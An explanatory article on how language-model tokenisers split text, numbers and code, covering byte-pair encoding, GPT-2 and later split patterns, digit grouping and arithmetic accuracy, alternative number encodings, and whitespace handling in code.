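# How Tokenisers Split Code and Numbers, and Why Interpretability Starts from Tokens

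## From text to token ids

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. To continue a text, it takes the sequence of tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text that the model handles as single units. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, several symbols or several digits. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce. Each token in the list has a whole number, its token id, and the model receives only these ids.

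Developers settle the tokeniser before they train the model, and the model depends on it from then on. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, a written version of a video lecture, Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) attribute many odd behaviours to tokenisation, including trouble with spelling, reversing strings and simple arithmetic, and GPT-2's difficulty with Python code. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a public tokeniser that is simple enough to explain in full, so most of the examples below use it. How a tokeniser splits text also matters to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model computes internally, because the model keeps an internal state for each token.

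Text becomes ids in four steps: conversion to bytes, a first cut by rule, merging, and lookup.

### Bytes

Version 15.1 of Unicode, the international standard for characters, gives a number to each of 149,813 characters. Karpathy and Turgutlu argue against feeding those numbers directly to a model because the list is very long and changes whenever the standard does.

UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text, writes each character as one to four bytes, where a byte is a number from 0 to 255. Unaccented English letters, the digits 0 to 9 and the usual symbols of programming languages take one byte each. For example, "h" is 104 and "7" is 55. The letter "é" takes two bytes and a Korean syllable takes three. Since any text can be written with these 256 values, a tokeniser that starts from bytes can encode every character.

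Bytes alone produce long sequences, though. One sample paragraph with some emoji has 533 characters and is 608 bytes long. A model can process only a limited number of items at once (1,024 for GPT-2), and the computation needed to relate them to each other grows quickly with their number. GPT-2's tokeniser therefore starts with the 256 bytes and adds longer pieces built from them.

In actual code, the first two steps are reversed. The tokeniser makes the first cut on characters, because the rules for it refer to letters and digits, and then converts each piece to bytes.

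### The first cut

Pre-tokenisation is the first, rule-based split of a text, and no later merge may cross the boundaries it sets. GPT-2's rules fit into one regular expression, a compact notation for describing strings. The expression has six alternatives separated by vertical bars, listed below in order. At each point in the text, the program tries them in that order, splits off everything the first match covers, and continues from there. Most of the examples here come from *Demystifying GPT-2’s Pre-Tokenization*, in which the blogger bearbearyu1223 ran the pattern on about sixteen test strings while taking a Stanford course on language models.

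- `'(?:[sdmt]|ll|ve|re)` covers English contractions: an apostrophe followed by s, d, m, t, ll, ve or re. "can't" becomes "can" and "'t".
- ` ?\p{L}+` covers a run of letters in any script, with one optional space in front. "hello world" becomes "hello" and " world". Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can end up as one piece.
- ` ?\p{N}+` covers a run of digits of any length, again with an optional space. Later tokenisers limit that length, which matters for arithmetic.
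- ` ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+` covers a run of anything that is not whitespace, a letter or a digit. "(seriously)!!!" after a space becomes " (", "seriously" and ")!!!", and the "():" in a line of Python stays together.
- `\s+(?!\S)` covers a run of whitespace, but only up to a point where no visible character follows directly.
- `\s+` covers whatever whitespace is left, such as a single line break right before a word.

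The contraction rule covers only lower-case letters and the straight apostrophe, so "CAN'T" splits into three pieces, "CAN", "'" and "T". The word "can’t" with a typographic apostrophe also splits into three.

The fifth alternative decides where spaces go. If the text is three spaces followed by the word "spaces", the program first tries to match all three spaces, finds a letter directly after them, and backs off to two. The next character is then a space, so the condition holds and the two spaces form a piece. The letter rule takes the third space as its optional space, so the result is "  " and " spaces".

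Joining a space to the word after it saves tokens. Nearly every word in running English text has a space before it, so giving each space its own token would almost double the number of tokens in an ordinary sentence. The drawback is that "world" at the start of a line and " world" in the middle of a sentence are different strings, each with its own vocabulary entry and id. The ids don't show that the two are related, so the model has to learn this from examples.

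Later tokenisers kept the scheme but changed the details. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) analyses the pattern of cl100k, a later OpenAI tokeniser with close relatives in the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The pattern's letter rule accepts one leading symbol of almost any kind, not just a space. Its digit rule stops after three digits, and its symbol rule also takes in the line breaks that follow. Contractions now match in upper case too, which introduced a fault. When a quotation opens with 'Does, the pattern treats 'D as a contraction and leaves "oes" behind. Anyone who runs such a model has to reproduce this fault, because the model learned from text split this way. Zai and Klampanos warn that using a tidier pattern without retraining would hurt the model's performance.

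In the Llama 3 pipeline, rule-based pre-tokenisation took 22.8% of the encoding time on code and 19.8% on mathematical text, compared with 11.1% on English. The paper attributes the larger shares to code and mathematics leaving fewer pieces for the next step to merge.

### Merging

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds the vocabulary by repeatedly counting all adjacent pairs of pieces in a training text, joining the most frequent pair into a new piece, and adding that piece to the vocabulary. It began as a data compression method, and Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch brought it to machine translation in *Neural machine translation of rare words with subword units* (2016).

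A standard teaching example has a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. To keep it short, leave out the spaces. Each word starts as a string of single letters, ten different letters in all. The pair counts are then:

- e+s and s+t: 9 each (six from "newest", three from "widest")
- w+e: 8 (two from "lower", six from "newest")
- l+o and o+w: 7 each (five from "low", two from "lower")
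- n+e and e+w: 6 each
- w+i, i+d and d+e: 3 each
- e+r: 2

Two pairs tie at 9. An implementation needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, and here we merge the pair that comes first in the corpus, e+s. The first four merges are as follows.

| Merge | Highest counts before it | New piece | The four words after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e+s 9, s+t 9, w+e 8 | es | l o w / l o w e r / n e w es t / w i d es t |
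| 2 | es+t 9, l+o 7, o+w 7 | est | l o w / l o w e r / n e w est / w i d est |
| 3 | l+o 7, o+w 7, n+e 6 | lo | lo w / lo w e r / n e w est / w i d est |
| 4 | lo+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6 | low | low / low e r / n e w est / w i d est |

The first merge also changes other counts. The count for w+e drops from 8 to 2 because the "e" in "newest" is now part of "es". The program therefore has to count again after every merge. Over the four merges, the corpus shrinks from 79 pieces to 47, and the vocabulary grows from 10 entries to 14.

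To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits each word into its smallest units and applies the learned merges in the order in which it learned them, without any further counting. The word "lowest", which does not occur in the corpus, starts as l o w e s t. Merge 1 gives l o w es t, merge 2 gives l o w est, merge 3 gives lo w est and merge 4 gives low est. The two resulting tokens happen to match the English stem and ending. None of the four merges applies to "newer", an equally ordinary word, so it stays as five tokens, n e w e r. The words differ because "low" was frequent enough in the corpus for an early merge, while "new" would not have formed until the sixth, and grammar played no part.

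The example also assumes that merges stay inside words, which only the first cut, pre-tokenisation, guarantees. Karpathy and Turgutlu ran the pair count on their 608-byte paragraph without it. The most frequent pair, with 20 occurrences, was "e" followed by a space, so the first merge would have joined the last letter of one word to the space before the next. GPT-2's pattern rules out that merge because it always keeps the space before a word with that word.

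### Ids, and one real encoding

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker added by hand. Each entry has an id, and the last step of tokenisation is to look up the id of each token. For the text "Hello world", the pattern splits the text into "Hello" and " world", the merges join each piece into a single token, and the lookup returns 15496 and 995. GPT-2 receives only these two numbers. The word "Tokenization" becomes two tokens, with ids 30642 and 1634.

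Token ids are labels, and their size has no meaning as a quantity. The id for "world" is 995 and the id for "Hello" is 15496, but this doesn't rank one word below the other. The same is true of tokens made of digits. GPT-2's tokeniser keeps 127 as one token and splits 677 into two, and the ids don't indicate the value of either number.

To convert ids back to text, the tokeniser looks up the bytes of each token and joins them in order, which loses nothing, including spaces. A single token may not be readable on its own, because a rare character of three or four bytes may be split across several tokens, each holding only a fragment of it.

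### From an id to a prediction

The model first uses each id to look up a row in an embedding table, which has one row for every vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). The rows start out random, and training adjusts them. After training, a token's row holds whatever the model has learned about that token in isolation.

A row can also stay close to its random initial values. Earlier GPT models gave unrelated responses when users asked about "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Karpathy and Turgutlu list among the effects of tokenisation. The usual explanation is that this string, a Reddit user name, was common in the text used to build the vocabulary but nearly absent from the text used to train the model. The string therefore got its own token, but training barely changed that token's row.

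From here on the model keeps one vector for each token position, that is, for each place in the sequence. "Hello world" has two positions and so two vectors. Researchers call the running vector at a position its residual stream. Each layer of the network calculates something and adds the result to the vector, so a later layer receives the sum of everything that came before. In outline, for the token t at position i:

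```
x_i  =  E[t_i] + P[i]
x_i  ←  x_i + attention output at i         (in every layer)
x_i  ←  x_i + feed-forward output at i      (in every layer)
p(v) =  exp(u_v · x_i) / Σ_k exp(u_k · x_i)
```

E is the embedding table, and P holds a vector for each position in the sequence, so that the model can distinguish between occurrences of the same token. Many newer models encode position differently. The outline leaves out some rescaling between the steps.

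Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each position, the model calculates positive weights, which add up to one, for that position and every earlier one. The attention output is the weighted average of vectors derived from the residual streams at those positions. A layer does this several times in parallel, and each copy, called an attention head, sets the weights in its own way. The feed-forward step works on each position separately.

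In models of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The vector for " world" can therefore contain information about "Hello", but not the other way round. When a number or name is split into several tokens, the vector for its last token is the first that can contain information about the whole number or name.

The last line of the outline turns the final vector into a prediction. Each vocabulary entry v has an output vector u_v. The model multiplies it with the final residual stream to get a score, and the formula converts the 50,257 scores into probabilities that add up to one. At the position of " world", these are the probabilities for the third token. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends its id to the sequence and runs the model again. Because the model also writes in tokens, the way text is split affects its answers as well as how it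 reads questions. A model can write "127" in one step if its vocabulary has an entry for that number. With single-digit tokens it needs three steps, and the 1 is fixed before the model produces the 2.

### Special tokens, probes and patching

A special token is one that developers add by hand to mark structure. GPT-2 has one, which separates documents in the training text. Chat models have several, which open and close each turn of a conversation. Many models also expect every text to begin with a start token, often written BOS for "beginning of sequence". No merge produces these tokens, so the tokeniser has to handle them separately from ordinary text.

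A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on vectors copied from a model. For example, the researcher could collect the residual streams at the last token of many numbers and train the probe to predict the tens digit. If the probe succeeds on numbers outside its training set, the digit can be recovered from the vectors, though the model may not use it.

Activation patching addresses that question. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the vector at one layer and one position from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the second run's answer moves towards the first run's, the output depends on something in that vector.

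### A token belongs to one tokeniser

Token ids and token counts therefore depend on the tokeniser. Id 995 is " world" in GPT-2 but may stand for a different string in another tokeniser. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and working out how much text that is requires knowing how Llama 2's tokeniser splits text.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a changed tokeniser and said that the same input could now produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, checked this with Anthropic's counting service. The Opus 4.7 system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, came to 7,335 tokens under the new tokeniser and 5,039 under the old one, a factor of 1.46, which is above the stated range. A 30-page PDF, mostly text, came to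 60,934 tokens against 56,482, a factor of 1.08. The price per token had not changed, so Willison expected the model to cost around 40% more to use. Two documents are a small sample, but they show that the ratio can vary considerably with the kind of text.

This tokeniser appears to have spread from the Opus line to the smaller models without being replaced. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 uses it. The notes for Claude Sonnet 5 mention "a new tokenizer" and about 30% more tokens than on Sonnet 4.6, which could mean a second change. But Sonnet 5.5 keeps Sonnet 5's tokeniser, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, and the *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, for a small model released in October 2026, describes the "same tokenizer as Claude 4.7 and later models". Together, the guides suggest there was only one change.

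With the new tokeniser, a limit of 4,000 tokens holds less text than before, and Anthropic tells developers not to reuse old counts. The higher count means that the new tokeniser cuts text more finely overall, but neither Anthropic's figures nor Willison's show where the new cuts fall, which is what matters most to anyone interested in how the model handles numbers or code.

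## How numbers are cut, and what that does to arithmetic

Anyone can check where a public tokeniser cuts a number. GPT-4's tokeniser splits 8302080 into three tokens, while the tokeniser for Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, splits it into seven. A digit's value depends on its place counted from the right, but tokenisers start cutting from the left.

### Three ways to cut a number

GPT-2's tokeniser splits a run of digits using only its learned merges, so frequent groups of digits have their own tokens and rarer ones may not. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, plotted all the three-digit strings for a tokeniser of this kind. Nearly all multiples of ten had a token, but there was otherwise no clear pattern, and 710 can have a token while 711 has none. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, counts 819 of the thousand numbers from 0 to 999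 as single tokens in GPT-2. Because of these gaps, two four-digit numbers can split at different points. Researchers who tested arithmetic on such models often put spaces or commas between the digits to make each digit a separate token.

Other developers don't merge digits at all. Google's PaLM and the first two generations of Meta's Llama use one token per digit. Ten tokens then cover every whole number, and a 7 is the same token wherever it occurs. The drawback is that long numbers take many tokens, with a nine-digit number taking nine.

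OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, cl100k, splits numbers from left to right into groups of three digits, leaving any remaining one or two digits as the last group. Every string of one, two or three digits has its own token, 1,110 in all, so numbers of the same length always split in the same way. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI wanted shorter sequences so that a model could train on more numerical data for the same number of tokens.

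The newer rule also separates a digit from the space before it. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), a guide to the company's tokeniser library, "2 + 2 = 4" takes five tokens in GPT-2's encoding and seven in cl100k. GPT-2's encoding gives the "2" at the start the id 17 and the " 2" after the plus sign the id 362. In cl100k both digits have the id 17, and the space before the second is a separate token.

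The original GPT-3 used r50k_base, which is GPT-2's encoding under another name, although Singh and Strouse name p50k_base, the one in their plot. OpenAI lists r50k_base for "GPT-3 models like davinci" and p50k_base for later models (the Codex programming models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003). A copy of the model list from OpenAI's tiktoken repository, hosted by GeneNetwork, has the same assignment. The difference hardly matters for numbers, because p50k_base reuses the split pattern of r50k_base in a copy of tiktoken's encoding definitions on Glama, and OpenAI says the two usually produce the same tokens outside code.

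### Which open models use which

The best evidence of how a tokeniser cuts numbers is its split pattern. *tiktoken 3.5.1* on Docs.rs, a third-party Rust version of OpenAI's library, contains the patterns for several open model families. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured token counts for 9, 10, 99 and 100. Llama 3 uses one token for each number, while Gemma and Qwen use one more token for each added digit. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator built into Llama 3.1 8B, confirms by testing that this model groups digits in threes from the left. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) covers more families, but only distinguishes single-digit from multi-digit tokens.

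| Digits per token | Open models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Varies (plain BPE) | GPT-2, GPT-J, the first OLMo | Docs.rs for GPT-2, Singh and Strouse for the others |
| Up to three, from the left | Llama 3 to 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and R1, gpt-oss | Docs.rs; *IGC* for Llama 3.1 |
| One | Qwen 2.5 and 3 | Docs.rs |
| One | Gemma, Mistral | *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* |
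| One | Llama 1 and 2 | Singh and Strouse |
| One | Phi-3, CodeLlama | *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* |
| Several, grouping not stated | OLMo 2, Phi-4, Pythia | *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* |

The newest models in the table, gpt-oss and Qwen 3, date from 2025. The Mistral entry may not apply to the company's newer Tekken tokeniser, since the Rust library uses the three-digit rule for Tekken, while the papers that cover Mistral list it as single-digit.

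Among closed models, the GPT-5 series uses the o200k_base encoding, according to *tiktoken rs* on Docs.rs. That encoding also puts at most three digits in a token. Singh and Strouse list the 2023 model Claude 2.1 as using plain BPE, but Anthropic has changed its tokeniser since then.

### One addition, cut from either end

Two grouping methods split the numbers in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 into the tokens below. Left-to-right grouping counts off three digits at a time from the first digit, while right-to-left grouping starts from the last.

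| Number | Left-to-right | Right-to-left |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| 3529456 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| 11831536 | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, every column lines up. The last tokens add up to 536, the middle ones to 831 and the first ones to 11. Each token of the answer depends on the two tokens in its column and on whether the column to its right produces a carry.

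When digits are grouped from the left, the token 830 stands for 830 ten-thousands. The answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its first token, 118, stands for 118 hundred-thousands. Adding column by column gives 1182, 1153 and 6, which become 1183, 153 and 6 after the carry from the middle column. Joined together, these give the correct digits, but the answer is split into 118, 315 and 36. Its second token combines the last digit of 1183 with the first two digits of 153, and its third combines the last digit of 153 with the 6. The model also has to determine that the answer will have eight digits before it writes the first token, because a seven-digit answer would be split at different place values.

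The difficulty disappears when the answer has no more digits than the addends. For 2302080 + 3529456 = 5831536, left-to-right grouping splits the addends into 230 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6 and the answer into 583 · 153 · 6, so the columns match again.

With left-to-right grouping, the size of a number is also unclear until its end. A leading token 830 stands for 830 in a three-digit number and 8.3 million in a seven-digit one. Later tokens can't affect the vector at 830, so that vector can't contain the number's size unless earlier text indicates it.

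Counting from the left can still be convenient. The calculator in *IGC* reads digits out of the model's vectors, where the first token always holds the first three digits, whatever the length of the number. Finding the units digit would require knowing that length. *IGC* also tried a calculator that aligned digits from the right, but in many cases its training failed to converge.

### The experiment of 2023

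Singh and Strouse tested whether the grouping of digits affects answers, using the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they couldn't choose the tokens directly and instead wrote the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080. No token in cl100k combines digits with a comma, so the tokeniser splits the number at every comma, leaving groups of three digits counted from the right.

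The main test had 90 random additions, ten for each combination of addend lengths from seven to nine digits. Without commas, every addend was three tokens long. Each prompt began with solved examples in the same format as the problem, and the models always chose the most probable next token. With eight examples, the accuracies were:

| Model | Left-to-right (no commas) | Right-to-left (commas) |
|---|---|---|
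| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

For GPT-3.5 this means 68 correct answers without commas and 88 with them. With only one example, it scored 68.5% without commas and 95.6% with them, so more examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Commas change more than the token boundaries, so Singh and Strouse ran controls for two other explanations. One was that the format might have been more familiar, because the training text probably contained many numbers with commas. They replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hashes, as in 8#302#080, and accuracy stayed about the same. Few documents contain numbers separated by hashes, so familiarity is an unlikely explanation.

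The commas also add tokens, and every extra token gives a model more computation before it finishes the answer. To test this, Singh and Strouse put separators into the left-to-right groups, as in 830,208,0, which matched the token count of the comma format. Performance often got worse, and the model sometimes added zeros to the end of a number. This format is unusual enough to cause errors itself, so the control does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens very well. In another control, they kept the numbers intact and added spaces around the plus and equals signs. This lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, close to the 247 of the comma version, but accuracy did not recover.

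### Where the errors were

To find out which problems GPT-3.5 got wrong, Singh and Strouse generated a larger set of 1,300 problems, with 100 for every possible combination of addend and answer lengths between seven and nine digits. The answer was as long as the longer addend in 900 problems and longer than both addends in the other 400.

With left-to-right grouping, the model missed 56 of the 900 but answered only 33 of the other 400 correctly (8.25%). With right-to-left grouping, it missed 25 of all 1,300.

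In 600 of the 900 easier problems, the two addends had different lengths, so their left-to-right tokens didn't line up with each other. The model still solved most of these, so a mismatch between the addends seems to do little harm as long as the answer lines up with the longer addend.

When GPT-3.5 got one of the 400 problems wrong, it always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, except in the 0.5% of cases where it gave no valid answer or one of the wrong length. Sometimes it also got the fifth, sixth or seventh digit wrong. The fourth digit was slightly more likely to be off by one than by any other amount, but otherwise the errors were spread fairly evenly.

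The fourth digit is the first digit of the answer's second token. In the worked example, the answer begins with 1183 and its first token is 118. The remaining 3 comes from the addends' first tokens, while the 1 and the 5 after it come from their second tokens. In all 400 problems, the answer is one digit longer than the longer addend, so its fourth digit always lines up with the last digit of that addend's first token. The pattern fits a model that adds group by group and then fails to move the leftover digit across the token boundary. But Singh and Strouse had no access to the model's internal vectors, and the mechanism remains unknown.

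General difficulty is a poor explanation, because accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of carries. Carries may account for the few errors outside the 400 problems. Of these, 24 of the 25 errors with right-to-left grouping and 51 of the 56 with left-to-right grouping were off by one in the last digit of an output token, which is the digit that changes when the next group produces a carry.

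GPT-3.5 could avoid most of the loss in accuracy by rewriting the problem. Singh and Strouse gave it problems without commas, along with examples that repeated the problem with commas before answering it. Its accuracy was then close to its accuracy on problems that already had commas. It improved less when the examples put commas only in the answer and didn't repeat the problem. The model could evidently convert one grouping to the other, but it got the full benefit only when it wrote out the converted problem first.

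Versions of GPT-3.5 from June and November 2023 showed the same weakness. The gap was much smaller in the June version of GPT-4 than in the March version, but it grew again in November's GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse propose that larger models overcome the grouping better and that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller than GPT-4, but this is a guess because OpenAI hadn't published the sizes.

### What is known about newer models

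Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), which used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Researchers can supply token ids directly to an open model, so they don't need commas to regroup the digits. The paper tested the model on additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, once with the canonical tokenisation (the sequence the tokeniser itself produces) and once with the digits regrouped from the right. It reports better performance with the regrouped digits. The text was the same in both cases, so separators can't explain the improvement. The result comes from a single, fairly small model, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

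Long addition may no longer be hard enough to reveal a gap on the strongest models. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Addition was almost perfect, even in models that wrote little or no reasoning before the answer.

Multiplication and division were much harder. Models without reasoning stayed below 60% on a score that roughly measures the share of leading digits they get right before the first error. Reasoning helped a great deal but took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check this for the closed ones, so they treat those scores as upper bounds. They attribute part of the token use to splitting numbers into several tokens. This test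 didn't vary the tokeniser, so it can't separate the effect of splitting from the difficulty of multiplying long numbers in writing.

Singh and Strouse's "gold experiment" would be to train the same model on the same data several times, changing only the digit tokens. But three-digit tokens fit more text into the same number of tokens, so the runs would have to differ in either the amount of text or the amount of computation.

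Kreitner and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, training GPT-2-type models from scratch on number tasks and ordinary text. Single-digit tokens consistently outperformed tokens of up to three digits, although they needed the longest sequences. The choice of tokens affects what the model has to write as well as what it reads, and *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* finds that the output tokens determine the learning task.

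### Other ways to represent a number

Some researchers want to replace digit tokens altogether. Three of their proposals, xVal, FoNE and BitTokens, use a single special token for any number and a formula to encode the number's value in that token's vector. To produce a number, the model predicts the special token, and an additional output step calculates the value from the final vector.

xVal, which Golkar and colleagues proposed in 2023, multiplies one learned vector by the number. The vector for 4 is twice as long as the vector for 2. This makes size explicit, but models rescale their vectors between steps, which would erase large differences in length. xVal therefore has to squeeze all its inputs into the range from −5 to 5. If 10 million becomes 5, then 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 differ by only 0.0000005, which is too little for calculations at the low precision that models often use.

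FoNE, from Zhou and colleagues (2026), represents a number as a set of clock hands. One hand goes round once every 10 units, the next once every 100, and so on, with further hands for decimal places. The vector contains the cosine and sine of each hand's angle:

```
cos(2πx / 10^k),  sin(2πx / 10^k)        for each period 10^k
```

A network can add two numbers by adding their angles, without carrying. On the hand with a period of 100, 27 is at 0.27 of a turn and 48 is at 0.48, which add up to 0.75, or 75. On the hand with a period of 10, 0.7 and 0.8 add up to one and a half turns, and the half turn left over stands for the final 5. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues prove that a network would in effect have to recover the digits from the angles, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back into angles.

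Their own proposal, BitTokens, uses the 64-bit format in which computers usually store decimal numbers:

```
x = (−1)^s · (1 + f) · 2^(E − 1023)
```

One bit holds the sign s, eleven hold the exponent E, and 52 hold the fraction f. For example, 5 is 1.25 × 2², so s is 0, E is 1025 and f is 0.25. Each bit fills one place in the vector, as −1 or 1. BitTokens also includes the bits of 1/x, because dividing by a number is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal. For output, the model estimates a probability for each bit and rounds it to 0 or 1. The format covers numbers up to about 1.8 × 10^308 with 15 to 17 significant digits.

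Kreitner and colleagues trained small models with each of these encodings. Models using xVal did poorly on every task, even after the researchers made its scaling logarithmic. Those using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Those using BitTokens were nearly perfect on comparisons and the four basic operations, and their predictions of ordinary text didn't suffer.

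Digit tokens kept an advantage over the single-token encodings in one task, calculating the mean of several numbers. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the extra passes through the network. A model that writes an answer digit by digit can do part of the work at each step, while a model that writes it as a single token has to produce the whole result at once. None of the encodings did well on exponentiation or standard deviation.

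All these comparisons come from small models. For a large one, Kreitner and colleagues note that the software would still have to recognise numbers reliably in running text, handle different notations, and print each result with the right number of decimal places. The effect on memorised facts and on word problems is also unknown.

A less drastic option is to keep the digit tokens and add information about the number's value. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, insert a special token before every number. A small network calculates that token's vector from the value, the sign and the number of digits, so the model gets the number's size before its first digit. When the model is writing a number, the value isn't available yet, so the method uses a projection of the model's current internal vector instead. Training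 must cover both situations, which doubles the compute required.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic, comparison and conversion tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. They report that it beat their baselines across formats, tasks and number lengths. The numbers had at most seven digits, so the test doesn't cover the longer numbers in Singh and Strouse's experiment.

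In *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, Chetverina (2026) proposes grouping digits in threes from the right and marking each group with its size, so that 1234567 becomes 1m, 234k and 567. Decimal places have their own marks and are padded with zeros to groups of three. This should help with the well-known error of judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, since the decimal parts become 110p and 900p. The padding also makes 0.1 and 0.100 identical, which loses information in prices and measurements, so Chetverina suggests an optional extra token to preserve the original length.

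The marks could be separate tokens, which would add ten entries to the vocabulary, or form part of the digit tokens, which would add as many as 10,000. Chetverina expects more stable training and fewer errors, but the paper contains no experiments.

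## How code is cut, and what reformatting does to answers

Compilers and interpreters, the programs that run source code, also start by cutting text into tokens. Their lexer does this according to the grammar of the programming language. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `x+1`, which a lexer always cuts into an identifier (`x`), an operator (`+`) and a literal (`1`). It cuts `x + 1` into the same three tokens, because the spaces have no meaning there. A parser then arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the program.

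A language model's tokeniser does not follow the grammar of the code it splits. GPT-4's cl100k encoding happens to split `x+1` at the grammatical boundaries, into `x`, `+` and `1`, but it splits `x + 1` into four pieces: `x`, the plus sign with the space before it, a single space, and `1`. It splits `1+x` into two, `1` and `+x`.

The differences are larger in a real program. This is a short Python function:

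```
def run():
    return self.sortedLst
```

The table shows how Python's lexer and three of OpenAI's split patterns cut the code. The patterns come from openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*, an archived copy of OpenAI's tokeniser library. ␣ stands for a space and ⏎ for a line break.

| Cut by | Result |
|---|---|
| Python's lexer | `def · run · ( · ) · : · ⏎ · indent · return · self · . · sortedLst` |
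| GPT-2 | `def · ␣run · (): · ⏎␣␣␣ · ␣return · ␣self · . · sortedLst` |
| cl100k_base (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | `def · ␣run · ():⏎ · ␣␣␣ · ␣return · ␣self · .sortedLst` |
| o200k_base (GPT-4o to GPT-5) | `def · ␣run · ():⏎ · ␣␣␣ · ␣return · ␣self · .sorted · Lst` |

The last three rows show only the first cut, so a piece may still end up as several tokens.

### Spaces, indentation and line breaks

Whitespace makes up a much larger share of tokens in code than in prose. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) found that whitespace accounted for between 13% and 18% of the tokens that three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-2-2b, had to predict in code, compared with about 3% in Wikipedia text. The whitespace tokens in code were mostly line breaks and indentation, while those in prose were plain spaces.

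*TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects a model, distinguishes four ways of handling whitespace:

- Some tokenisers turn every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks into a single space, which loses information.
- Some keep each run together in the first cut and let the learned merges decide how to divide it.
- Some do the same but use a fixed set of tokens for runs of certain lengths.
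- Some give every whitespace character its own token, which loses nothing but makes heavily indented text very long.

The first method is unsuitable for Python, where indentation is part of the syntax. If the line `save()` comes after the indented body of a loop, its own indentation determines whether the program saves once or on every pass. Without the indentation, the two programs produce the same tokens. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, tested how often four tokenisers could reproduce code files exactly, using 540 files in 18 programming languages. BERTurk, an older Turkish tokeniser, reproduced none of the files, two others reproduced 49% and 96%, and the new model's tokeniser reproduced all of them. It had learned eleven tokens for runs of spaces, covering most lengths from 3 to 16.

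GPT-2 belongs to the second group. The Codex models' encoding, p50k_base, has 24 more entries than GPT-2's. The extra entries are probably runs of spaces, since the two encodings differ mainly on code.

OpenAI's cl100k also handles line breaks differently from GPT-2, which puts a line break in the same piece as the indentation after it. In cl100k, a line break joins any punctuation directly before it, as in `():⏎`, and otherwise forms a separate piece with any blank lines. The indentation starts a new piece, so four spaces are tokenised the same way after a blank line as anywhere else. A line break that shares a token with a bracket also has no separate vector inside the model.

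cl100k also handles tabs differently from GPT-2. Its letter rule accepts a tab as the leading symbol, so a tab followed by `return` is one piece instead of two.

The symbol rule in o200k_base also takes in slashes after the line break. If a line of Java ends in a semicolon and the next line begins with a `//` comment, the semicolon, line break and slashes form one piece, `;⏎//`. The o200k pattern in the Rust library on Docs.rs leaves out this slash, so anyone who needs the exact tokens should use OpenAI's own file.

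Neither encoding represents the depth of indentation directly. A line indented by four spaces has a piece of three spaces, and a line indented by eight has a piece of seven. If both pieces are in the vocabulary, each line has one indentation token, and the model has to learn from examples which id means the deeper level. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenisers, measures this for Python by calculating the rank correlation between a line's nesting depth and the number of whitespace tokens at its start. A tokeniser with one token for every length of run would score badly on that measure, even though it preserves the indentation perfectly.

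### Brackets and other symbols

All three OpenAI patterns keep adjacent symbols together, and common combinations have become single tokens. One example from Li and colleagues is `():⏎`, which ends a Python function header. A lexer splits it into four units, which the model can write in one step. However, a prompt that stops after the closing bracket ends in the middle of that token, which can distort what the model writes next.

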